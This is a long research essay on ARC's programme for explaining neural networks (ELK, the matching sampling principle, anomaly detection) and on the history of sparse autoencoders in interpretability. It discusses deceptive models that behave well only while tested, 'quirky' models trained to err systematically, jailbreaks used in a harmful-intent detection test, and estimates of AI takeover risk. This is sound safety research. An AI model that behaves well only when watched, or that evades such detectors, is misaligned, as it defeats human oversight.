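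A theorist who left ARC in January 2025 published a long account of the obstacles that year. The theorist worried most that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training text, and anyone explaining the model has to treat this as a brute fact. But a method that allows brute facts too readily might also let people treat the model's good behavior whenever they ask for it as a brute fact, and this could also be true of a deceptive model. The theorist thought ARC's full plan had roughly no chance of working, and understood that former colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20 percent.

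During 2025, ARC took up a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* is about how accurately one can estimate the average of some quantity a network computes, such as how often another system would classify its actions as catastrophic. The obvious method is to run the network on N random inputs and average the outputs. The expected squared error is then V/N, where V is the variance of the outputs. This method is impractical for very rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using a few million samples in total, and multiply the results.

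ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that understanding a network's structure never has to do worse than sampling. For any type of network, there should be an algorithm that takes the network's parameters and a short explanation of their structure, runs for about as long as N samples would take, and has an average squared error of at most V/N. The average is over randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation for a single question could simply contain the answer.

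The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that a network will behave the same way on untried inputs as on those it has tried. Suppose it runs a network on 100 of 2ⁿ possible inputs and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. If the algorithm's estimate without these runs would have been 0, it would now answer 100/2ⁿ, because nothing it has found implies that the remaining outputs are also 1. A model that behaves well only while people are testing it would defeat sampling, because its behavior on the tested inputs doesn't carry over to the rest.

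By June 2026, anomaly detection had become an optional part of the plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer of ARC writes that it is mostly on the back burner, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts that his colleagues can. He also writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and pass it to an estimator. In answer to the worry about brute facts, he argues that ARC can safely learn about the world's data from samples, because nothing has shaped that data the way training has shaped the model, to look good to people and perhaps to fool them. ARC had spent very little time working out this answer concretely.

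So far, ARC's estimators have succeeded mainly on easier networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of numbers determines the next. The networks it covers have random connection strengths, so they have learned nothing. The method works out how the distribution of numbers changes from layer to layer, and for wide networks it is more efficient than sampling. AIcrowd, a company that hosts technical contests, says the method breaks down as the networks get deeper and calls the eventual goal of handling trained networks "remarkably hard". In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd opened a contest to improve these estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. Entrants predict numbers, so the organisers can score them without inventing a counterexample to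 each proposal.

### What the ten percent refers to

Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the original report, returned to lead ARC in 2026 after working for the US government. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of networks trained on real-world data, automatically and efficiently, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot.

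The first of his two bets is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which training does automatically. He gives the second bet less than even odds, but the history of mathematics makes him somewhat hopeful, because people have generally managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand.

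Xu's one third and Christiano's one tenth are different people's estimates of different achievements, so the gap between them doesn't show that an estimate fell. Xu's estimate was for a worst-case solution to ELK, with no deadline, while Christiano's was for one organisation's programme for explaining networks, with a deadline. The deadline alone could explain the difference. If a problem has a one-in-three chance of ever being solved, and any solution has a 30 percent chance of arriving in time, the chance of having one in time is 10 percent. Christiano could also have become much more pessimistic about ELK as Xu described it without his figure reflecting it.

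Christiano's return does not mean that he thinks success is likely. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20 percent to 19.6 percent, and considers this an exceptional result for a small group.

His other forecast is easier to test than the one in the original report. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He doesn't put a number on that probability, but he describes some of what he would look for. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and he told a commenter that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of very small ones, would be a huge milestone. ARC is also prepared to abandon any method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training. The twelve months had not ended by December 2026.

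In November 2026 Christiano made a broader statement. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves. This is consistent with an estimate of 10 percent for ARC's goals, but also with one of 40 percent.

### Experiments on real models

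Other researchers tried to find out what existing language models know. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which introduced contrast-consistent search. They gave a model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". A small classifier read the activations and produced a probability that each answer was true, p₁ for "yes" and p₂ for "no". Burns and colleagues gave the classifier no correct answers to learn from, and trained it only to make this quantity small:

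(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second prevents the classifier from answering 50 percent to everything. On average over six models and ten sets of questions, the classifier was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompts led a model to answer wrongly. This looked like a way to learn what a model knows without people having to know it first.

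But other properties are consistent in the same way as truth, as Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). For any property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", a classifier gets a perfect score if it calls "yes" true when the property is present and "no" true when it isn't. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to each question, the search often found which word had been added instead of which answer was true. What a person would believe is usually consistent too, so a human simulator could also pass.

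In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, trained "quirky" models whose answers they could check. The models answered correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and made systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to detect one property in a model's activations. On a standard measure of how well a score separates true statements from false ones, the models' answers did worse with Bob in the prompt than with Alice. The best probe recovered 89 percent of that difference, and 75 percent on questions harder than those in its training.

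Detecting anomalies proved less dependable. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors on quirky models. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

According to an undated update from EleutherAI, its researchers developed their detectors on Mistral 7B and kept Llama 3.1 8B for a final check. On Llama, the detectors performed similarly on arithmetic but poorly on everything else. Most of them measured how far new activations were from those in ordinary cases. They worked well when Alice's and Bob's activations were far apart compared with their overall spread, and in Llama the two were closer together. Using a sparse autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations made little difference.

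Llama was also less quirky, and on three of the datasets at least one of the two characters didn't behave as intended, so the detectors had less to find. But on others the model clearly answered differently for Bob, and the detectors still did badly. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

The successes with probes are weak evidence about whether ELK can be solved in the worst case. ARC wrote in 2022 that existing models don't pose hard instances of ELK. It proposed some small test problems and expected ordinary training to solve them, because there was little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator. Mallen's probes would therefore probably have worked whether or not a worst-case solution exists. The results matter more to people who, like Xu's critic, would settle for a method that works on the models developers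 build.

ARC could have learned more from the failures of the anomaly detectors, since it thought existing models pose hard anomaly detection problems and that a solution might well carry over to harder cases of ELK. But those detectors measured distances between activations, whereas ARC proposed comparing explanations. By Winer's account, no version of that proposal can be tested yet.

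## Why did the first sparse-autoencoder results make neural networks look easier to interpret?

Most interpretability researchers want explanations of neural networks that people can read, whereas ARC would accept explanations that only an algorithm can use. In September 2022, a group led by Anthropic researchers argued that superposition was an obstacle to readable explanations, and that every method of dealing with it looked very difficult in a large language model. Three researchers at another company then posted unfinished results from a very simple method. In October 2023, Anthropic called the main remaining obstacle a matter of engineering.

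### More features than neurons

The obvious way to interpret a network is to check which inputs each neuron responds to. This works for some neurons in image classifiers, such as those that respond only to curves or only to dog snouts, but it seldom works in language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

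Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a possible reason, which they call superposition. They treat a feature, such as the text being in Korean, as a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of activity across many neurons that gets stronger when the feature is more strongly present. If all the directions had to be at right angles, a layer of 512 neurons could represent only 512 features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

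In one experiment, a tiny network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. It kept only the two most important when the features were usually present, but kept more than two when they were rarely present.

Overlapping directions are useful only when features are rare enough that few are present at once. Suppose the five directions point outwards from the centre of a circle, 72 degrees apart, and the network measures how far its activations point along each one. If one feature is present with strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the other two read −0.81. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set anything negative to zero, which leaves only the right feature. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both present with strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. The same procedure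 then leaves only the absent feature.

Language is full of rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people who are not especially famous, including several of the researchers themselves, whose names presumably make up less than a millionth of the training text.

The researchers cared about superposition mainly because of safety. If people could list every feature in a network, they might be able to show that no feature connected with deception is involved in a particular behaviour, and they might notice dangers nobody had thought to look for. Without superposition, the list of neurons could be that list. Superposition also prevents researchers from finding features one at a time by removing each direction once they identify it, because removing one direction also removes parts of others.

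Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: build networks without it, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary network afterwards, or combine the two. In their tiny networks, a penalty on activity eliminated superposition, but the networks then performed worse. They expected the drop to be large in a real language model, though they hoped a different design might avoid it. They thought that even an uncompetitive network without superposition would be a powerful research tool.

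### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find the directions afterwards, researchers can look for a set that lets them rebuild the layer's activations on every input from just a few directions. They need this restriction because if a layer has 256 dimensions and represents 512 features, they have only 256 numbers from which to work out 512 strengths, and infinitely many combinations fit. If only about five features are present at a time, most of those combinations use far too many features to be the right one.

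Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this in December 2022, in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture is an AI safety startup, and the three presented the work as an interim report with preliminary results. They used a network with a single hidden layer. It takes in a set of activations x, computes a strength for each entry in a dictionary of directions, and adds up the directions in those proportions:

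c = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dc.

Here c is the list of strengths, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts W, b and D together to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second, called an L1 penalty, is α times the sum of the strengths, where α is a number the researchers choose. The researchers don't specify in advance what the features are.

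The penalty favours descriptions that use few directions. For example, three directions might lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, with activations of length 1 pointing along the middle one. The middle direction alone rebuilds these activations with a total strength of 1. The outer two also rebuild them perfectly, but each needs a strength of 1, for a total of 2, so training will favour using the middle direction alone.

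The penalty also has a side effect, which a reader worked out in the comments on Conjecture's report. Suppose the autoencoder has to rebuild the number 2 with a single feature, and α is 1. If it gives the answer x, it pays

(2 − x)² + x.

An L1 penalty makes a sparse autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present, even when it has found exactly the right feature. Suppose the feature's true activation is 2 and the loss is the squared error plus the absolute value of the estimate. An estimate of 2 gives a loss of 2, but an estimate of 1.5 gives 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, which is the minimum.

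### Recovering features that the researchers had planted

The Conjecture team began with artificial data because nobody could check whether a dictionary learned from a real network's activations was correct. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the true features. They then made about 15 million examples, each by adding together about five features on average, with a random strength for each feature. They made some features more common than others and some likely to appear together, as they expected of real features.

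Their recovery score was the mean max cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For each true feature fᵢ, the researchers found the most similar direction dⱼ in the learned dictionary, and then averaged over all h true features:

MMCS = (1/h) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ).

If three features had best matches of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the score would be 0.9. A dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.2 on the artificial data, because some would happen to point roughly the right way.

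The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely when the sparsity penalty α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. This held for dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features, so researchers who didn't know the number could guess high. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder rebuilt the data well but found the wrong features. The team and a couple of other researchers they talked to had thought this might happen in general. The team reported "slight surprise" that such a simple method worked, and posted the result mainly to let others know that they didn't need a more complicated method.

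The results were surprising for what they showed about the method, not about language models. Recovering a few active features from too few measurements is computationally very hard in general, so people had reason to expect a small network trained in the ordinary way to fail. But the team had built the data from fixed directions that were rarely active together, which is the structure the autoencoder is designed to find. They also pointed to a textbook proof that minimizing an L1 penalty can recover such features. The method could work perfectly on artificial data and still find nothing in real networks if they store information differently.

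Readers of Conjecture's report made similar objections. Some thought that two features per dimension was far too easy. One pointed out that all the artificial features had the same range of strengths, and suggested training a network to compute something in superposition and then trying to recover its features. Sharkey agreed that real networks probably have much more interference between features, which could explain a lot of the trouble the team had next.

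### The first language model

The team then trained a six-layer language model with about 31 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and applied autoencoders to its activations. They had developed three indirect ways to tell whether a dictionary was the right size. In the artificial data, when a dictionary was too large, some of its entries never became active. Dictionaries of different sizes also learned similar features if they were large enough, and the two parts of the training loss stayed nearly constant over the range of penalties that worked.

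The plots from the language model looked different. Even the largest dictionaries had no inactive entries in the layer the Conjecture team examined most closely. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features, and the losses did not show a clear best size. The team listed possible causes, including noise, dictionaries that were too small and autoencoders that had not finished training. It also considered that language models might have no consistent features to recover. That would have been much worse news, because more work or computing power might have fixed the other problems.

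One commenter noticed that larger dictionaries seemed to need a larger α in the plots from the artificial data, and asked whether the researchers were accidentally dividing the penalty by the dictionary size. They were averaging the strengths instead of adding them up, a choice Sharkey later called "pretty silly". Doubling the dictionary therefore halved the penalty on each entry, so the researchers had to search for the right penalty and the right size together.

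Taken at face value, the lack of inactive entries meant that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, or about 400 per dimension. The team called this very weak, tentative evidence. Their results had made features look easier to find, but if the estimate was right, a dictionary for one of the largest models might cost more than training the model itself, and researchers would want to make new dictionaries repeatedly during training. The team wrote that building models without superposition now looked "increasingly attractive".

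### A smaller model and the first replications

In January and February 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made the artificial data harder, with eight features per dimension, and used a language model with 16 dimensions instead of 256 (*Minor sparse coding update*). The plots for the artificial data and the language model now looked much more alike. They suspected that the earlier autoencoders had been severely undertrained. They tentatively estimated that a layer of 64 neurons had between 512 and 1,024 features, and that people could easily label about 600 of them.

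Their slides describe 31 features chosen at random. One responds to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to the second digit of years such as 1950, and another to Greek letters. The researchers marked six as certainly or possibly responding to unrelated things, and one as possibly inactive. Some of the others also look mixed, such as one that responds to both the word "parking" and the fragment "Im".

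This was encouraging, but the slides have no comparison with neurons. A few neurons are interpretable too, and people easily see patterns in a handful of examples. Sharkey and colleagues listed a comparison with neurons and random directions among their next steps.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other people had to write their own to check the results. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs repeated the experiments on artificial data in early June 2023 and released their code. Two weeks later, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* reported that they had replicated all the core results on small language models, with 32 dimensions. The replications made it unlikely that a coding mistake at Conjecture explained the success, but they couldn't show whether the method would work on a useful model.

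### Testing features against neurons

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to two existing models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. To judge automatically whether a feature was readable, they gave a language model passages where the feature was active and had it write a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". A model then used only this description to predict how active the feature would be on other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between the predictions and the real activity, so a perfect description would score 1.

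On average, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than individual neurons, random directions or the directions found by two standard statistical methods. But the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. The scores were also not high in absolute terms, with the first five features in one dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in later layers may be more complicated, or that their effect on the output, which the automatic procedure left out, would explain them better.

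They also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, a language model should predict "Bob" as the recipient. The researchers ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied the strengths of some features from that run into the original one. They needed to change fewer features than with one of the standard methods to move the prediction the same distance towards "Vanessa". They concluded that it is "possible to resolve superposition in language models using a scalable, unsupervised method", a much broader claim than their evidence from two fairly small models supported.

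### Anthropic's larger study

Anthropic had been working along similar lines and published its results in October. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) first explains why the team had given up on building networks without superposition. They had trained networks in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but single neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

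Anthropic's explanation uses four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Anthropic concluded that it could not train models whose neurons each had one meaning, the approach that had once seemed cleanest, so finding features after training became much more important.

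Bricken and colleagues had also tried more sophisticated methods of extracting features. They came to prefer the sparse autoencoder partly because it is weak. A stronger method might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot use, whereas an autoencoder is about as simple as one of the network's own layers. It can also be trained on very large amounts of data. They trained theirs on 8 billion sets of activations, roughly 500 times as many as Conjecture had used, and found that more data made the features clearer.

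The researchers studied a network with only one layer of the kind they wanted to interpret, containing 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and concentrated on one with 4,096. To compare its features with neurons, one of the researchers scored a sample of both without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activity, because many neurons seem to have one meaning when they are most active but turn out to have several when they are less active. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

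Anthropic's language model, Claude, also wrote a description of each feature or neuron, then used it to distinguish words that the feature or neuron made more likely from words chosen at random. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 percent. This is useful evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, without information about what the network did with them afterwards.

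One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the places where the feature is active, and 98 percent of those where it is strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of languages, so someone examining the neurons one by one would never have found this feature. In a second network, which differed only in its random starting point, the researchers found a feature whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with the Arabic feature's.

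They also checked whether the method would find impressive features in a network that had learned nothing, a test with no equivalent in Conjecture's early work. They shuffled the network's connection strengths, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on its activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single word or symbol, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. So the richer features in the trained network came from its training, and weren't just something an autoencoder will find in any text.

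It is less clear how much of the network these features explain. Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the network predicted text. This did 21 percent as much damage as switching the layer off, so they say the features recover 79 percent of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary of features recovered 94.5 percent. They warn against reading too much into these percentages, because the last few percent may depend on a very large number of rare features. Their comparisons also leave out 460 of the 4,096 features, which were inactive or almost never active.

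Larger dictionaries also split existing features into several. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and a larger one had many more. The researchers couldn't make sense of one of the three until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Some of this splitting seems to reflect real distinctions, but it suggests that a language model, unlike Conjecture's artificial data, may have no correct number of features. This may partly explain why Conjecture's dictionaries of different sizes disagreed. Bricken and colleagues had no systematic way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one, and described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent.

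### From science to engineering

Anthropic wrote when it announced the results that, for the first time, it felt that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". Nobody attached a probability to this, so it is hard to judge how much estimates changed, but the comparison with 2022 makes it clear that they became more optimistic.

Other researchers reacted similarly. Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on a different one-layer model, and wrote in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* that he was excited to see how well the method would scale. He could interpret a significant fraction of his features. But more than half were almost never active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which he couldn't interpret.

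*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a member of Cunningham's team, describes both groups as pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work, and treats the two papers as a form of replication. The teams studied different parts of different models, so their agreement was better evidence than either result alone. The replication was not fully independent, because both teams were following up the same ideas with nearly the same method, and a weakness in that method would have affected both results.

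The search for features was still expensive. Bricken and colleagues calculated that for a layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large would need about 20 billion parameters. They thought training it might cost more than training the original model, as Conjecture had feared ten months earlier. They were optimistic anyway, partly because the companies that build the largest models are good at difficult engineering. Good engineering might make such a dictionary possible to build, but it wouldn't ensure that the dictionary was useful. They wrote that even if autoencoders solved superposition completely, people would still face at least one other fundamental barrier, getting from a huge number of separate features to an understanding of the whole model.

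## Did sparse autoencoders bear out the early optimism?

In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. OpenAI did the same with GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a collection for its open Gemma 2 models. Dictionaries for large models were therefore not too expensive to build, though Conjecture and Anthropic had feared they would be. Dictionaries for small models came to need little computing power. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for a model with two billion parameters in about 12 hours each on one graphics processor. But even with larger dictionaries, researchers could not tell whether the features were the ones the model used, because nobody had a list of the model's own features to compare them with.

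The reconstructions were also worse than the usual scores suggested. Researchers often compared the damage from using an SAE's reconstruction with the damage from switching a layer off, which is how Anthropic had arrived at its 79 percent in 2023. Switching a layer off does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score well. Suppose a model's average loss is 2.0, switching the layer off raises it to 10, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.4. The SAE has recovered 95 percent of the difference, but getting a model's loss from 2.4 down to 2.0 by training can take enormous compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a language model predicting text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's SAE work on GPT-4, basically agreed.

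### A test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that didn't require knowing the true features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some easier task possible. They wanted a task that people could score without relying on interpretability, and a fair comparison with a good existing method.

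The researchers chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. Many of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text added to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. A request counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains.

The training set had about 4,000 examples, with four jailbreaks and two kinds of harmless rewording. The final test had 3,850 examples from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless rewordings, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A detector that had only learned to recognise the jailbreaks in the training set would do badly on this test.

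The existing method was a linear probe on the activations of a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters. The alternative was a probe that could use only one to 50 SAE features. Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do better on familiar examples because it has more information, but it could also pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They thought a probe limited to a few readable features would be less likely to do this, and so might be more accurate on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

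Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar examples, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Single SAE features did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data and was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

The team suspected that its SAEs might be the problem, because it had trained them on ordinary text rather than chatbot conversations. It trained them further on chat data, and also trained new ones on chat data alone. Both approaches helped about equally, but the further training closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

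The SAE lost some of the necessary information before the researchers chose any features. When they trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, its score fell by only about 0.001 on the training examples but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. After the further training, the drop on the unfamiliar examples was still 0.039.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the probes on SAE features had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not help. The SAE might also lack some of the right concepts or represent them badly, which better training could perhaps fix. Or it might represent accidental patterns as well as it represents real signs of harm, so that limiting a probe to a few features didn't stop it from learning those patterns. They guessed that more than one of these explanations was true.

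### The decision to do less

Smith and colleagues found their result disheartening, but wrote that it would not have changed their plans on its own. Other groups had also got disappointing results when they used SAEs to make models forget dangerous knowledge or to steer their behaviour, and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAEs did.

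*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, had made the broadest comparison. According to Smith and colleagues, it tested probes on a wide range of datasets, and SAE features rarely gave the best results. The features had an advantage only when many of the training labels were wrong, and possibly when there was little training data. They did better on simple concepts for which the SAE had one highly relevant feature. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and DeepMind's test, so the studies agree partly because the same people thought the comparison was worth making.

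Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting requests to misuse biology. They used each feature's highest strength anywhere in a prompt, which helped when the evidence was scattered. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method did not systematically outperform another kind of probe that can also use evidence from the whole prompt.

By this time researchers had also found many faults in the features. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature for "God" that might also respond to vaguely religious text, or to text with no connection to religion, and reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results. Features also often fail to respond when they should. For instance, if a dictionary has one feature for animals and another for dogs, an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving the animal feature inactive whenever the text is about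 a dog, so anyone relying on the animal feature would miss that text.

DeepMind's team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. It thought that SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer any time soon and that they "plausibly never will be". It also guessed that the field had over-invested in SAEs, since investing so much made most sense when they might transform everything else researchers wanted to do with interpretability. The team gave no probabilities, but its view was much less optimistic than in October 2023, when Nanda was excited to see how well the method would scale. The team kept SAEs as one of its tools, and warned that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental problem from one that somebody will fix.

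### A failure of autoencoders or of interpretability?

Sam Marks of Anthropic disagreed with part of this conclusion in a social media exchange that he copied into the comments on DeepMind's post. He thought that even if an SAE divided a model's activations into readable features with nothing missing, a probe limited to a few of those features might do no better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar examples. In his view, the experiment had tested whether probes generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, no improvement to SAEs would have changed the result.

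Marks wrote that when a simpler method does as well as an SAE, people should lower their opinion of what the SAE achieved, but they may also have to accept that fewer tasks need interpretability at all. The balance between these two conclusions depends on the simpler method. If it is another way of understanding the network, the credit should move from SAEs to a different part of interpretability. But a linear probe is usually just a classifier, and nobody examines the direction it has learned. Marks therefore thought that linear probes outperforming SAEs should count against interpretability as a whole.

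One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe mattered. The researcher would have been happy with a small gap, but thought a large one implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. The team disagreed about how much weight this one experiment deserved.

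Marks's objection weakens the experiment considerably. If even a perfect SAE would often have lost, losing is poor evidence that DeepMind's SAEs were far from perfect. Smith and colleagues admitted that they had become much less sure what an ideal SAE should do. But the objection doesn't apply to the test on the full reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction would have preserved all the information, so that result shows a fault in the SAEs, although a fairly small one.

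Another commenter thought the test was unfair because it began with a human definition of harm. The model may have a slightly different concept, which agrees with the human one 98 percent of the time. An SAE that correctly found the model's concept would still do worse than a probe trained on the human one. The commenter suggested using SAE features to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read.

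Marks conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features had good reason to be disappointed. This hope, which researchers call "enumerative safety", was much of the reason Elhage and colleagues had cared about superposition in 2022. Marks had never relied on it. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful.

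### Readable features from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended Anthropic's 2023 check on a shuffled network to models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the connection strengths with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and use the descriptions to judge where those features were active. The features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

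Part of the explanation may be that the text already has the structure an SAE looks for. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and only a few of the numbers in z are not zero. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z.

Multiplying by W turns the directions into the columns of WD, but the same few are active, so an SAE may be able to find them even if W is random. Real networks also contain steps other than matrix multiplication. In small examples, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve this sparse structure and some that they strengthen it, but did not settle which effect matters more.

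The features themselves were different. Those in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, and didn't become more varied in later layers as those in the trained networks did. This fits what Anthropic's researchers had seen when they read their shuffled network's features by hand. So Heap and colleagues' result mainly counts against the automatic score, because a feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe and can score as well as one that responds to an abstract idea.

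Smith and colleagues describe another way an average score can mislead. A layer with 1,000 dimensions might have a dictionary of 100,000 features. If 99,000 of them each detect one particular pair of words, and the other 1,000 alone rebuild the activations but make no sense, the average feature will still look extremely readable. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

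### Artificial data again

In 2022, Conjecture's SAEs recovered almost all the features that researchers had planted in artificial data. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the exercise with four modern SAE designs and much more crowded data.

| | Conjecture | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 256 | 100 |
| Planted features | 512 | 3,200 |
| Features per dimension | 2 | 32 |
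| Average number active at once | about 5 | 20 |

Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because people commonly use dictionaries of about that size or larger on real models. This crowding makes absent features much harder to distinguish from present ones. Suppose every active feature has strength 1, and someone measures how far the activations point along each planted direction. In Conjecture's data, an absent feature would typically measure about 0.14 above or below zero, so it would hardly ever look like a present one. In the newer data, it would typically measure about 0.45 above or below zero, and about 40 absent features would measure higher than 1.

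The researchers gave each SAE the right number of features and the right average number active at once, two numbers that nobody knows for a real model. In the more realistic version of the data, some features were present in about one example in 16 and others in three in a million. Three of the four SAE designs recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 43 percent.

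Even so, all four designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, because they found the most common features. The most common 9 percent of features account for nearly 60 percent of all feature occurrences in the data, so an SAE can rebuild much of it without finding most of the features. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a dangerous tendency that a model shows only in rare circumstances.

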